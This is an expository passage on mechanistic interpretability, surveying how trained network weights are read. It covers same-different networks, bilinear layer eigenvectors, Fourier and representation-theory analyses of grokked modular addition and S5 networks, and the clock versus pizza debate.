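A stronger test of weight pictures would start from a prediction of what the weights should look like. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, make such a prediction for a network that decides whether two objects are the same. In the simplest version, each object, or symbol, is a list of d random numbers. The network is trained only on pairs built from L fixed symbols. In half of the pairs the two symbols are the same, and in the other half they differ. The test uses only new symbols, so memorising the training symbols is not enough.

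The network receives the two lists end to end as one input x of 2d numbers and computes

f(x) = (1/(γ√d)) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is ReLU, wᵢ holds the incoming weights of hidden unit i, aᵢ is its outgoing weight, and γ is a constant that the researchers choose. There are no biases. A positive f means "same" and a negative f means "different". Each wᵢ has two halves, one for each object.

Tong and Pehlevan first solve the task by hand with four hidden units.

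| Unit | Weights on the first object | Weights on the second object | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 1 | all 1 | 1 |
| 2 | all −1 | all −1 | 1 |
| 3 | all 1 | all −1 | −ρ |
| 4 | all −1 | all 1 | −ρ |

Let P be the sum of the numbers in the first object and Q the sum of those in the second. Unit 1 receives P + Q and unit 2 receives −(P + Q). ReLU keeps whichever is positive, so together they contribute |P + Q|. Units 3 and 4 contribute −ρ|P − Q| in the same way. Leaving out the positive factor in front, which can't change the sign,

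f = |P + Q| − ρ|P − Q|.

For a same pair, P = Q, so the second term is zero and f = 2|P|, which is positive. The network therefore classifies every same pair correctly, whatever the value of ρ.

For a pair whose correct label is "different", the network's classification depends on ρ. If P = 0.5 and Q = 0.3, then f = 0.8 − 0.2ρ. With ρ = 1, f is 0.6 and the network wrongly classifies the pair as "same", but with ρ = 10, f is −1.2 and the network correctly classifies it as "different".

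The success rate over all different pairs follows from a geometric argument. P + Q and P − Q are independent and have the same normal distribution. Plot |P − Q| along the horizontal axis and |P + Q| along the vertical one. The angle between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin to the plotted point is then equally likely to take any value from 0 to π/2. The network is right when |P + Q| is smaller than ρ|P − Q|, which means that the angle is below arctan ρ. The success rate is therefore

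arctan ρ ÷ (π/2) = (2/π) arctan ρ.

This rate is 50% for ρ = 1 and 93.7% for ρ = 10, where arctan ρ is 1.471. With equal numbers of same and different pairs, the overall accuracy is 75% for ρ = 1 and 96.8% for ρ = 10. High accuracy therefore requires large negative outgoing weights as well as the right incoming ones.

The two halves of units 1 and 2 point in the same direction (parallel), and those of units 3 and 4 point in opposite directions (antiparallel). Any pattern v can replace the ones in these weights, giving units of the form (v; v) and (v; −v). For different pairs, the squared sum averages 2|v|²/d in both kinds of unit. For same pairs, it averages 4|v|²/d in a parallel unit and 0 in an antiparallel unit. Tong and Pehlevan prove that no weights of equal length separate the two kinds of pair better by this measure. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of symbols and a network that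 has fixed outgoing weights and squares its sums instead of applying ReLU.

For ReLU networks, the account of training is approximate and not a proof. The gradient for first-layer weights is a multiple of the input, so each update adds or subtracts a scaled copy of a training pair. If a unit's outgoing weight is positive, training adds the pairs of identical symbols that activate it and subtracts the pairs of different symbols that activate it. A pair of identical symbols adds the same symbol to both halves of the weights, so the halves grow alike. Both halves end up as blends of training symbols, and since the symbols are random numbers, each half drawn alone would look like static. The structure is entirely in how the two halves relate, so anyone looking for recognisable shapes would miss it.

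### Rich and lazy training

The constant γ controls how far the hidden weights move during training. In lazy training, γ is small, which magnifies the network's output. Tiny changes spread over many weights are then enough to correct the answers, so the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values. In rich training, γ is larger and the learning rate is scaled to match, so the hidden weights have to change substantially. Tong and Pehlevan trained networks with γ from 0.00001 (lazy) to 1 (rich).

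The rich networks matched the prediction. Nearly all their hidden units had parallel or antiparallel halves, according to the sign of the outgoing weight, and the negative outgoing weights were generally larger in magnitude. These networks also needed very few training symbols. For three or more symbols, the approximate theory puts test accuracy at

½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 91% for three symbols and about 97% for five, regardless of the length d of the symbols. The measured accuracies agreed closely.

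Lazy networks could also learn the task, but often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols. According to the theory, the number required grows no faster than the square of d. The lazy networks' hidden weights showed no clear parallel or antiparallel structure, only a weak correlation between the alignment of the two halves of a unit's weights and its outgoing weight.

That weak correlation probably explains how a lazy network succeeds. The two halves of a random weight vector are almost never exactly at right angles, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.125 when d is 64. A unit whose cosine happens to be positive responds slightly more strongly to same pairs on average, and many such small differences can add up to a correct answer. As d grows, the cosines get closer to zero, which fits the larger number of symbols that lazy networks need.

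A network can therefore solve a task while its weight pictures stay close to random. A random-looking picture also does not imply that the network only memorised its training data. When Tong and Pehlevan added noise to the symbols, the lazier networks levelled off at lower accuracies than the rich ones, but at high noise they still tended to outperform an ideal classifier that uses only the training symbols.

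Two lazy networks with the same starting weights would have nearly identical first-layer pictures even after learning different tasks, while a rich and a lazy network trained on the same task would have very different ones. To compare tasks, the richness of training therefore also has to match. The scale of the output, the starting weights and the learning rate all affect it. Plotting only the change from the starting weights might reveal more in a lazy network, but Tong and Pehlevan plotted the weights themselves.

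### The same task with images

They then gave the same kind of network three visual versions of the task. In PSVRT, the network has to determine whether two blocks of random black and white pixels on a blank background match. Pentomino replaces the blocks with shapes made of five squares, and a rotated copy counts as the same shape. The third version uses pairs of photographs from CIFAR-100, which count as the same if both belong to the same one of the dataset's 100 classes. Each test used patterns, shapes or classes that were absent from the training data.

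For PSVRT and Pentomino, Tong and Pehlevan arranged each unit's weights in the shape of the image and drew them. The images were two patches wide, so each picture has four regions where a block or shape can appear. For the photographs, the hidden weights apply to features from VGG-19, a pretrained image classifier whose weights stayed fixed, so Tong and Pehlevan measured the alignment between the two halves of the hidden weights instead of drawing them.

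| Task | Rich training, positive outgoing weight | Rich training, negative outgoing weight | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSVRT | The same pattern in all four regions | Each region either identical to its neighbour or its exact opposite | No visible structure, much smaller weights |
| Pentomino | The same pattern in all four regions | Top regions the exact opposite of the bottom ones | No visible structure, much smaller weights |
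| CIFAR-100 | Halves tend to align | Halves tend to oppose each other | No relation between alignment and outgoing weight |

Tong and Pehlevan did not find it obvious why some regions match in units with negative outgoing weights, where every pair of regions might be expected to differ in sign. Counting pairs suggests a partial reason. Two matching blocks cancel in such a unit only if their regions have opposite weights, and at most four of the six pairs of regions can be opposite. This happens when two regions share a pattern and the other two have its negative. When matching blocks fall in either of the remaining two pairs, the unit wrongly counts towards "different", so units with another arrangement have to outweigh it.

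On PSVRT and Pentomino, richer networks generalised after training on fewer patterns or shapes, and they performed better on larger images. With photographs, the richest setting did worst, possibly because the network overfitted its limited training images. Tong and Pehlevan therefore measured the alignment in a network with γ = 0.1, where it was weaker than in the simple task but clearly present.

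The evidence from the image networks comes from inspecting their weights without intervening on them, and the PSVRT and Pentomino pictures show only the units with the largest positive and negative outgoing weights. For the simple task, the hand-made solution shows that parallel and antiparallel weights can solve it, and the accurate prediction of test accuracy is indirect evidence that trained networks use them. There is no equivalent check for the image networks. One possible test is to flip the sign of the weights for one region in every antiparallel unit, which should make a network confuse same and different pairs if this interpretation is correct.

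### Drawing a quadratic form

In all these networks, a reader has to combine each picture with the unit's outgoing weights, which is manageable for four units but not for several hundred. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this problem by using an architecture whose incoming and outgoing weights combine exactly into pictures for each answer.

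In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit has two lists of incoming weights, w and v. It computes both weighted sums and multiplies them, giving (w·x)(v·x), and applies no other nonlinear function. The score for one class, such as the digit 5, adds up these products with outgoing weights p:

score = Σ pₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx.

Q is a table with a row and a column for every pixel. Each entry is the coefficient for the product of two pixels, so a positive entry raises the score when both pixels are bright. A weighted sum of pixel products like this is called a quadratic form. The order of the two pixels doesn't affect their product, so we can replace the entries for (i, j) and (j, i) with their average, which makes Q symmetric without changing the score.

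Any symmetric table has a set of eigenvectors, here u₁, u₂ and so on, which are patterns of length 1 at right angles to one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and together they reproduce the score exactly:

score = λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + …

An eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn like a weight picture. The sign of its eigenvalue shows whether the pattern counts for or against the class, and the size shows how strongly.

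In the smallest example, an image has two pixels and the score is x₁x₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the score becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

These are the parallel and antiparallel patterns from the same-different task. One counts in favour of "same" when the pixels agree, and the other counts against it when they differ.

Because the weighted sum is squared, an input that matches the pattern and one that matches its negative have the same effect, so swapping the two colours of the picture changes nothing. For the edge pattern (−1, 0, 1), a matching edge and a reversed edge gave weighted sums of 6 and −6, and both become 36 when squared. An input that is bright in both the positive and the negative regions has little effect, because the two contributions cancel before squaring.

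Q also removes much of the ambiguity from weight symmetries. Reordering the hidden units leaves it unchanged, as does doubling w while halving v. The score for all possible inputs determines the symmetric Q completely. Two ambiguities remain in an image classifier. First, adding the same table to the Q of every class changes all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities don't change. Second, the networks of Pearce and colleagues pass the pixels through a linear embedding layer before the bilinear one. The researchers compute the eigenvectors for the embedded values and then use the embedding weights to turn them into images. Stretching the embedding in one direction and undoing the stretch in the next layer can therefore alter the images without altering any score. Multiplying the embedding into Q before computing the eigenvectors would avoid this.

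### Digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues trained this architecture on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and drew the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues for each class. For digits, the top eigenvector emphasises a curve segment typical of the digit or resembles a whole digit. For clothing, it detects local edges along an important contour, such as the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. The pattern is positive on one side of the contour and negative on the other, so equal brightness cancels out and the response is large only when the two sides differ.

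In the pictures for the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, each in a slightly different position, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative ones are harder to interpret, but generally mark features that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve in the top right. For the digit 4, the first negative eigenvector covers a part that would turn the 4 into a 9 if filled in. Negative eigenvectors can also determine the classification. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it correctly because the negative ones suppressed 5 far less than the other digits.

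The contrast between strokes and edges matches a difference between the images in the datasets. Digits are thin bright strokes, while many items of clothing are filled shapes that cover much of the same area and differ at their outlines. Because the images changed along with the labels, the contrast can't be attributed to the labels alone. A network trained to predict different labels for the same clothing images might also learn edges.

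There is some evidence that the digit pictures do not depend on the seed. Over five runs, the top eigenvectors from networks of equal size had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, generally higher for larger networks. Pearce and colleagues report this only for digits, so it is unclear how much the clothing pictures vary between seeds.

### How training noise changes the pictures

The pictures also change considerably with the training settings, even for the same task. Without regularisation, the digit eigenvectors concentrate on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting. Adding dense random noise to the training images makes the eigenvectors look much more like digits. This is probably because the noise makes every pixel vary, so a weight on a pixel that is otherwise almost always dark adds random error to the score, and training reduces that weight.

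Pearce and colleagues tried several other methods on the digit networks:

- **Weight decay** shrank many small eigenvalues towards zero, leaving fewer pictures to examine, but barely changed the eigenvectors themselves.
- **Dropout**, which switches off random units during training, had little effect even at high rates.
- **Shifting the images** by up to about 7 pixels made the patterns smoother and produced several copies of a pattern at different positions. The overfitted patches became smoother too, but did not disappear.
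- **Rotating or blurring the images** also left overfitted patches near the edges.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise**, which turns random pixels black or white, gave lower accuracy and less readable pictures than dense noise.

Their main text states that more noise leaves fewer important eigenvectors, but in the appendix they conclude from measurements that noise increases the number and weight decay reduces it. Noise does affect how the pictures look. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, also reports that noise between the layers made eigenvectors easier to interpret and sometimes improved performance. A comparison of two tasks therefore has to use the same noise for both, or one set of pictures may look more meaningful only because its network trained on noisier images.

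### What the pictures cost and how well they hold up

The eigenvectors describe the bilinear layer exactly, but a network of 512 units has hundreds of them per class. Most have eigenvalues close to zero. When Pearce and colleagues removed all but a handful for each digit, accuracy fell by only about 0.01%. This intervention on the weights shows that a few pictures per class account for nearly all of the digit network's performance.

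The larger drawback is that the method works only for bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues compared these layers in small language models with SwiGLU, the kind of layer common in large models at the time. SwiGLU reached the same loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but with equal training time the losses were nearly equal (1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.336 for SwiGLU). They also converted TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the extra nonlinear function during further training. Its loss was then about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long without the conversion.

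In a puzzle set by Stephen Casper in 2023, a network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either one particular handwritten 1 or the negative of that image. Other researchers had already worked out this rule from the original network, using the training data and a hint, so the correct answer was known. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its two scores. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target digit and was enough for the task on its own. The other visible eigenvectors seemed to reflect overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

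The result shows that an eigenvector picture can display a rule correctly, but the conditions were favourable. Pearce and colleagues already knew the rule, and a squared sum responds equally to a pattern and its negative, which is almost exactly what the puzzle requires. The network also needed biases to learn the threshold between "true" and "false", and without them it tended to learn patterns that did not generalise.

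They also tested the digit pictures by altering the input. If an eigenvector for the digit 3 raises the score for 3, then adding a suitable pattern to an image of another digit should make the network classify it as a 3. The eigenvector itself is a poor choice of pattern because it overlaps with the eigenvectors of other digits, so they calculated a mask m whose dot product is 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a selected set. They calculated the mask from the weights alone, without further training or running any images through the network.

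Adding such masks reduced accuracy much more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network misclassified more of the images as a 3. This held even for a network trained with noise. In a network trained without noise, a mask confined to the outer edge of the image was also effective, although the pixels there are lit in fewer than 1% of the images. The weights that appear as specks in that network's pictures therefore affected its answers.

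The masks confirm that these directions influence the digit network's decisions, but they don't test descriptions such as "responds to the top stroke of a 5". The mask for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector it came from does. Pearce and colleagues intervened only on digit networks, so the description of the clothing eigenvectors as edge detectors is based on their appearance.

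## Arithmetic networks whose weights make sense only after a change of coordinates

In the same-different networks, each half of a unit's weights looked random, but comparing the two halves revealed the structure. Networks that have learned arithmetic are harder to read because no part of the first-layer weights visibly matches any other. Their structure appears only after a mathematical transformation of the weights, and the right transformation depends on the task.

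### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps around to 0 on reaching a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 with modulus 12. The network is trained to take two numbers a and b between 0 and P − 1, where P is the modulus, and output the remainder when a + b is divided by P.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. A transformer combines the items of a sequence through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the items. This one had four attention heads, followed by 512 hidden units with ReLU. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got these right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to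 nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 7 comes between 6 and 8. The first weights, called the embedding, form a table with 113 columns and 128 rows. Column t lists the 128 values that represent the number t.

A picture of this table would probably look like noise, for two reasons. First, no nonlinear function separates the embedding from the weights that follow, so its rows can be mixed freely, as in a linear network. Second, each row is a sum of waves, most of them too fast to see. With modulus 5, for example, a cosine wave that completes two cycles over the numbers 0 to 4 has the values 1, −0.81, 0.31, 0.31 and −0.81, which don't look like a wave. In the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2, the values are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which fall and rise smoothly once. Sorting the columns of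 a real embedding would not help much, because waves of different frequencies need different orders.

### The Fourier transform of the embedding

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For a row of the embedding with entries r₀ to r₁₁₂, the coefficients for frequency k are

Aₖ = (2/P) Σ rₜ cos(2πkt/P) and Bₖ = (2/P) Σ rₜ sin(2πkt/P),

where the sums run over all the numbers t. With P = 113 there are 56 frequencies, each with two coefficients. Together with the row's average, that makes 113 numbers, as many as the row had at the start, so the transform loses nothing. Squaring a frequency's coefficients, adding them up over all 128 rows and taking the square root gives one magnitude per frequency. Mixing the rows can change these magnitudes, but a frequency that is absent from every row is absent from every mixture too.

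In Nanda and colleagues' network, a table of 14,464 apparently random weights had non-negligible magnitudes at only six of the 56 frequencies. The later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The particular frequencies have no special meaning. If the modulus is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero number d keeps all the sums correct, because da + db = d(a + b), but it turns each frequency into another one. Two networks trained on the same task can therefore have tall bars in different places, and comparing their charts bar by bar would exaggerate their differences. The small number of tall bars is a better sign of the task than their positions.

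### How waves add two numbers

Modulus 5 is small enough to work through by hand. Place the numbers 0 to 4 around a circle, 72° apart, and describe each by the cosine and sine of its angle. Then 3 is (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 is (0.31, −0.95). Adding the numbers means adding their angles, and the trigonometric identities do this by multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

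sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

The result, (−0.81, 0.59), is the position of 2, which is the remainder when 3 + 4 = 7 is divided by 5. The network scores each candidate answer c as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), which is highest when c is correct.

| Candidate answer to 3 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
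| Score from frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Using several frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones more clearly. With modulus 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could change which one scores higher. If the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.6.

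Nanda and colleagues traced these steps through the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, waves of a single frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variation in the unit's output. The weights from the hidden units to the answers had almost exactly ten independent directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. A weighted sum of the predicted cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

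They also tested the interpretation by ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the hidden units' output halved the loss. Removing those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The tall bars therefore correspond to what the network uses, and most of the remaining structure appears to be left over and to hurt performance slightly.

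Nanda and colleagues also used the same coordinates to track progress during training. They measured how well the network would perform with only its five final frequencies, and this restricted performance began to improve before performance on unseen pairs did. Test accuracy rose suddenly later, while weight decay was removing what the network had memorised.

### Coordinates for other operations

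The Fourier transform suits modular addition because waves repeat, just as the numbers wrap around. Multiplication needs the numbers in a different order. With modulus 5, the non-zero numbers are all powers of 2 (2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 3). Multiplying them adds their exponents modulo 4, so waves suited to multiplication would run through the numbers in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) shows that counting dominant frequencies tracked learning well for addition, but measuring the bias towards sines or cosines worked better for multiplication. Someone who tried only the ordinary transform could wrongly conclude that a multiplication network had no structure.

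Mathematicians treat all such tasks as group operations. Roughly, a group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two into a third, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The shuffles of five cards form the group S₅, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to such groups, using coordinates that come from representations. A representation ρ assigns a square matrix to each element of a group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination (ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)). On a clock, the matrix for a number is a rotation, and its entries are the cosines and sines in Nanda and colleagues' network. Each frequency corresponds to an irreducible representation, one that can't be split into smaller ones.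 The irreducible representations of S₅ include the sign representation, which assigns 1 to a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and the standard representation, which assigns a 4 by 4 matrix to each shuffle.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks learn the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in their embeddings, multiply them in the hidden layer, and score each answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. That sum is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. On a clock, the sum equals 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P), twice the score in the table above.

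Their main S₅ network had one hidden layer and no attention. Its embeddings used only the sign and standard representations, which account for 1 + 16 = 17 of the 120 possible directions. Of the 128 hidden units, 7 used the sign representation, 119 used the standard one and 2 were always off. Removing the part of the hidden layer's output that represents the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that depend on a or b separately had no effect, even though they accounted for about 77% of the variation in the standard units, while the ab part accounted for only 11%.

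Chughtai and colleagues then trained that architecture and a transformer on seven groups, with four seeds each, and reported the same kind of structure throughout. Across 50 S₅ networks that differed only in their seeds, they found variation in which representations the networks learned and how many. They concluded that networks share a family of solutions but differ in which members they learn.

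### Cards, cosets and the same weights

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S₅ experiment with the same set-up and found a different algorithm. They noticed that a hidden unit's weighted input from either shuffle took only a few distinct values.

A card game shows how that can be useful. Suppose a unit has to detect whether two shuffles move the card in position 1 to position 5. The first shuffle moves this card to some position m, and the second moves the card in some position n to position 5. The card that started in position 1 therefore ends in position 5 exactly when m = n. Let v assign the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. If the unit receives v(m) from the first shuffle and −v(n) from the second, its total input is zero exactly when m = n.

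Computing the absolute value |v(m) − v(n)| takes two ReLU units with opposite signs, as in the hand-made same-different network. A positive result rules out every answer that puts card 1 in position 5. Repeating the test for all 25 pairs of starting and final positions identifies the combined shuffle.

The value of m divides the 120 shuffles into five sets of 24. These sets are cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) divides the full group. A plot of the unit's 120 values for the first shuffle would look like noise if the shuffles were in arbitrary order, but sorting them by m would produce five flat bands.

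Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of all shuffles of five and six cards. For each hidden unit, they searched all the subgroups, 156 in S₅ and 1,455 in S₆, for the cosets on which the unit's values varied least. They then divided the sum of the variances within those cosets by the unit's overall variance. This ratio was below 1 for over 99% of the units and below one in a million for most. Removing the S₅ units whose ratio was 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

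Both descriptions can apply to the same weights. A 5 by 5 table of zeros and ones can record where a shuffle sends each card, and the standard representation is that table with its constant part removed. The five values of v sum to zero, so the card-game unit has no constant part and lies entirely within the standard representation. It uses a single representation in Chughtai and colleagues' coordinates and has flat bands when sorted by coset.

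The disagreement is about what the hidden layer computes with these weights.

| Observation | If the hidden layer multiplies matrices | If the hidden layer matches cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit uses one representation | Expected | Partly explained |
| Each unit takes few distinct values | Not predicted | Expected |
| Scores follow the sums of diagonal entries | Expected | Follows from counting the cosets that ab and c share |
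| Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers the loss | Not predicted | Expected |

Chughtai and colleagues supported the matrix multiplication account by recovering the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the hidden units' outputs. When they replaced the relevant outputs with those matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Their interventions mostly agreed with the coset account. Flipping the signs of the inputs from one shuffle reduced accuracy to 0%, because matching values no longer cancelled, but flipping the signs of the inputs from both shuffles left it at 100%. The absolute-value test is the most informative, because the coset algorithm needs |v(m) − v(n)| and each ReLU unit computes only half of it.

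### Turning an interpretation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined the same kind of network and found that both accounts were incomplete. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU units could multiply matrices. The coset account left much about the outgoing weights unspecified and omitted the bias.

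Wu and colleagues found a pattern that links the incoming and outgoing weights. The matrices of the standard representation of S₅ permute five evenly spaced vectors. A complete circuit has 5² = 25 hidden units, one for each ordered pair of these vectors, and the pair determines the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The incoming weights from one shuffle have this form exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets.

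The pattern also explains why networks in the earlier work learned the second representation of S₅ with 4 by 4 matrices much less often than the standard one. The second representation's smallest set of exchangeable vectors has ten members, so a complete circuit needs at least 100 hidden units, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

To check the explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores every wrong one. It then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right on any input where the margin is larger than this bound.

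For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, this method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every possible input. For about half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Inspection showed that the weights of many of these networks departed from the pattern, for example because some pairs of vectors had no hidden unit. A similar proof based on cosets alone gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network.

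Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof is only weak evidence against the coset account, because a better translation of the account into a proof might succeed. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction, which weakens the case for cosets. An intervention can therefore agree with a wrong interpretation. No account yet gives a guarantee for about half of these small networks.

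### The clock and the pizza

The S₅ dispute is about how to interpret similar networks, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that different networks learn different algorithms even for modular addition. They compared two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one with constant attention, which gave fixed weight to both numbers. Both networks placed the numbers on circles in their embeddings.

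The standard transformer appeared to use the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It needs multiplication, which attention can supply. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings, which gives the midpoint between two places on the circle. If the numbers have the angles α and β, the midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

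For a given answer, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. This is where the name "pizza" comes from. ReLU units can do this approximately, because two of them can form an absolute value and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. When t = (α + β)/2, this difference is approximately cos(α + β).

The drawback is that the first factor stays in the score. The clock gives the correct answer the score 1, but the pizza gives it only |cos((α − β)/2)|. With modulus 5, three pairs add up to 2:

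| Pair | Clock score, either frequency | Pizza score, frequency 1 | Pizza score, frequency 2 | Pizza total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.12 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.12 |

Numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Using several circles helps, since a pair that is far apart on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

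Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to small changes in each of the embeddings of a and b. The responses are the same if only the sum of the embeddings matters, but generally differ if the network multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread over all pairs. It is low for the pizza algorithm because its scores depend strongly on that difference.

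| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity partly reflects the architecture, since constant attention adds the embeddings regardless of what the network learns. The scores are stronger evidence. When individual circles were isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

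Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention partway between constant and standard. As the share of standard attention rose, the networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many solutions fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings by the study's strict criterion. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

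A Fourier chart of the embedding can therefore suggest that a network does modular addition, but it can't show whether the network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because both produce the same few tall bars. Telling them apart requires following the waves through the later layers or measuring the outputs.

### One family of solutions

Work from 2025 disputes that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, described both as versions of one procedure that combines partial information from several frequencies. They also found that a first-layer hidden unit's total, before ReLU, is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b:

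cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ),

where α and β are again the angles of the two numbers and φ and ψ are fixed shifts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, worked out what this implies. If the two shifts are equal, the total becomes

(cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

Every unit with that frequency then receives a blend of the same two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. Plotting the units' totals for all pairs of numbers gives the pizza's disc. If the shifts are independent, the totals depend on four quantities, and the plot is a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock can't occur in either case, because it would need the angle of the full sum at this stage.

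Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a pizza and a clock. In each network, they plotted the units' totals for one frequency. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variation, and both plots were discs. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the units in both kinds of transformer responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had associated with the pizza. A network that received the two embeddings side by side rather than added together learned the torus. Because a disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all these networks as one family.

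This is good evidence that the first hidden layer of a supposed clock looks much like that of a pizza, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same. In Chughtai and colleagues' S₅ network, the part of the hidden layer's output that mattered accounted for only a small share of the variation, so a disc that explains 99% of the totals may still leave out something important. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles and measured the outputs, the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on a − b, while the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. Two networks with the same disc would have to process it differently after the first layer to produce that contrast.

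## One convolutional architecture trained on different datasets and labels

The arithmetic networks were small enough for researchers to follow single waves through them. An image classifier can have millions of weights, and nobody knows in advance which coordinates suit its task. Most studies of convolutional networks therefore compare whole populations of units and measure how similar two networks are when they differ in seed, dataset or labels.

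### How far two seeds agree

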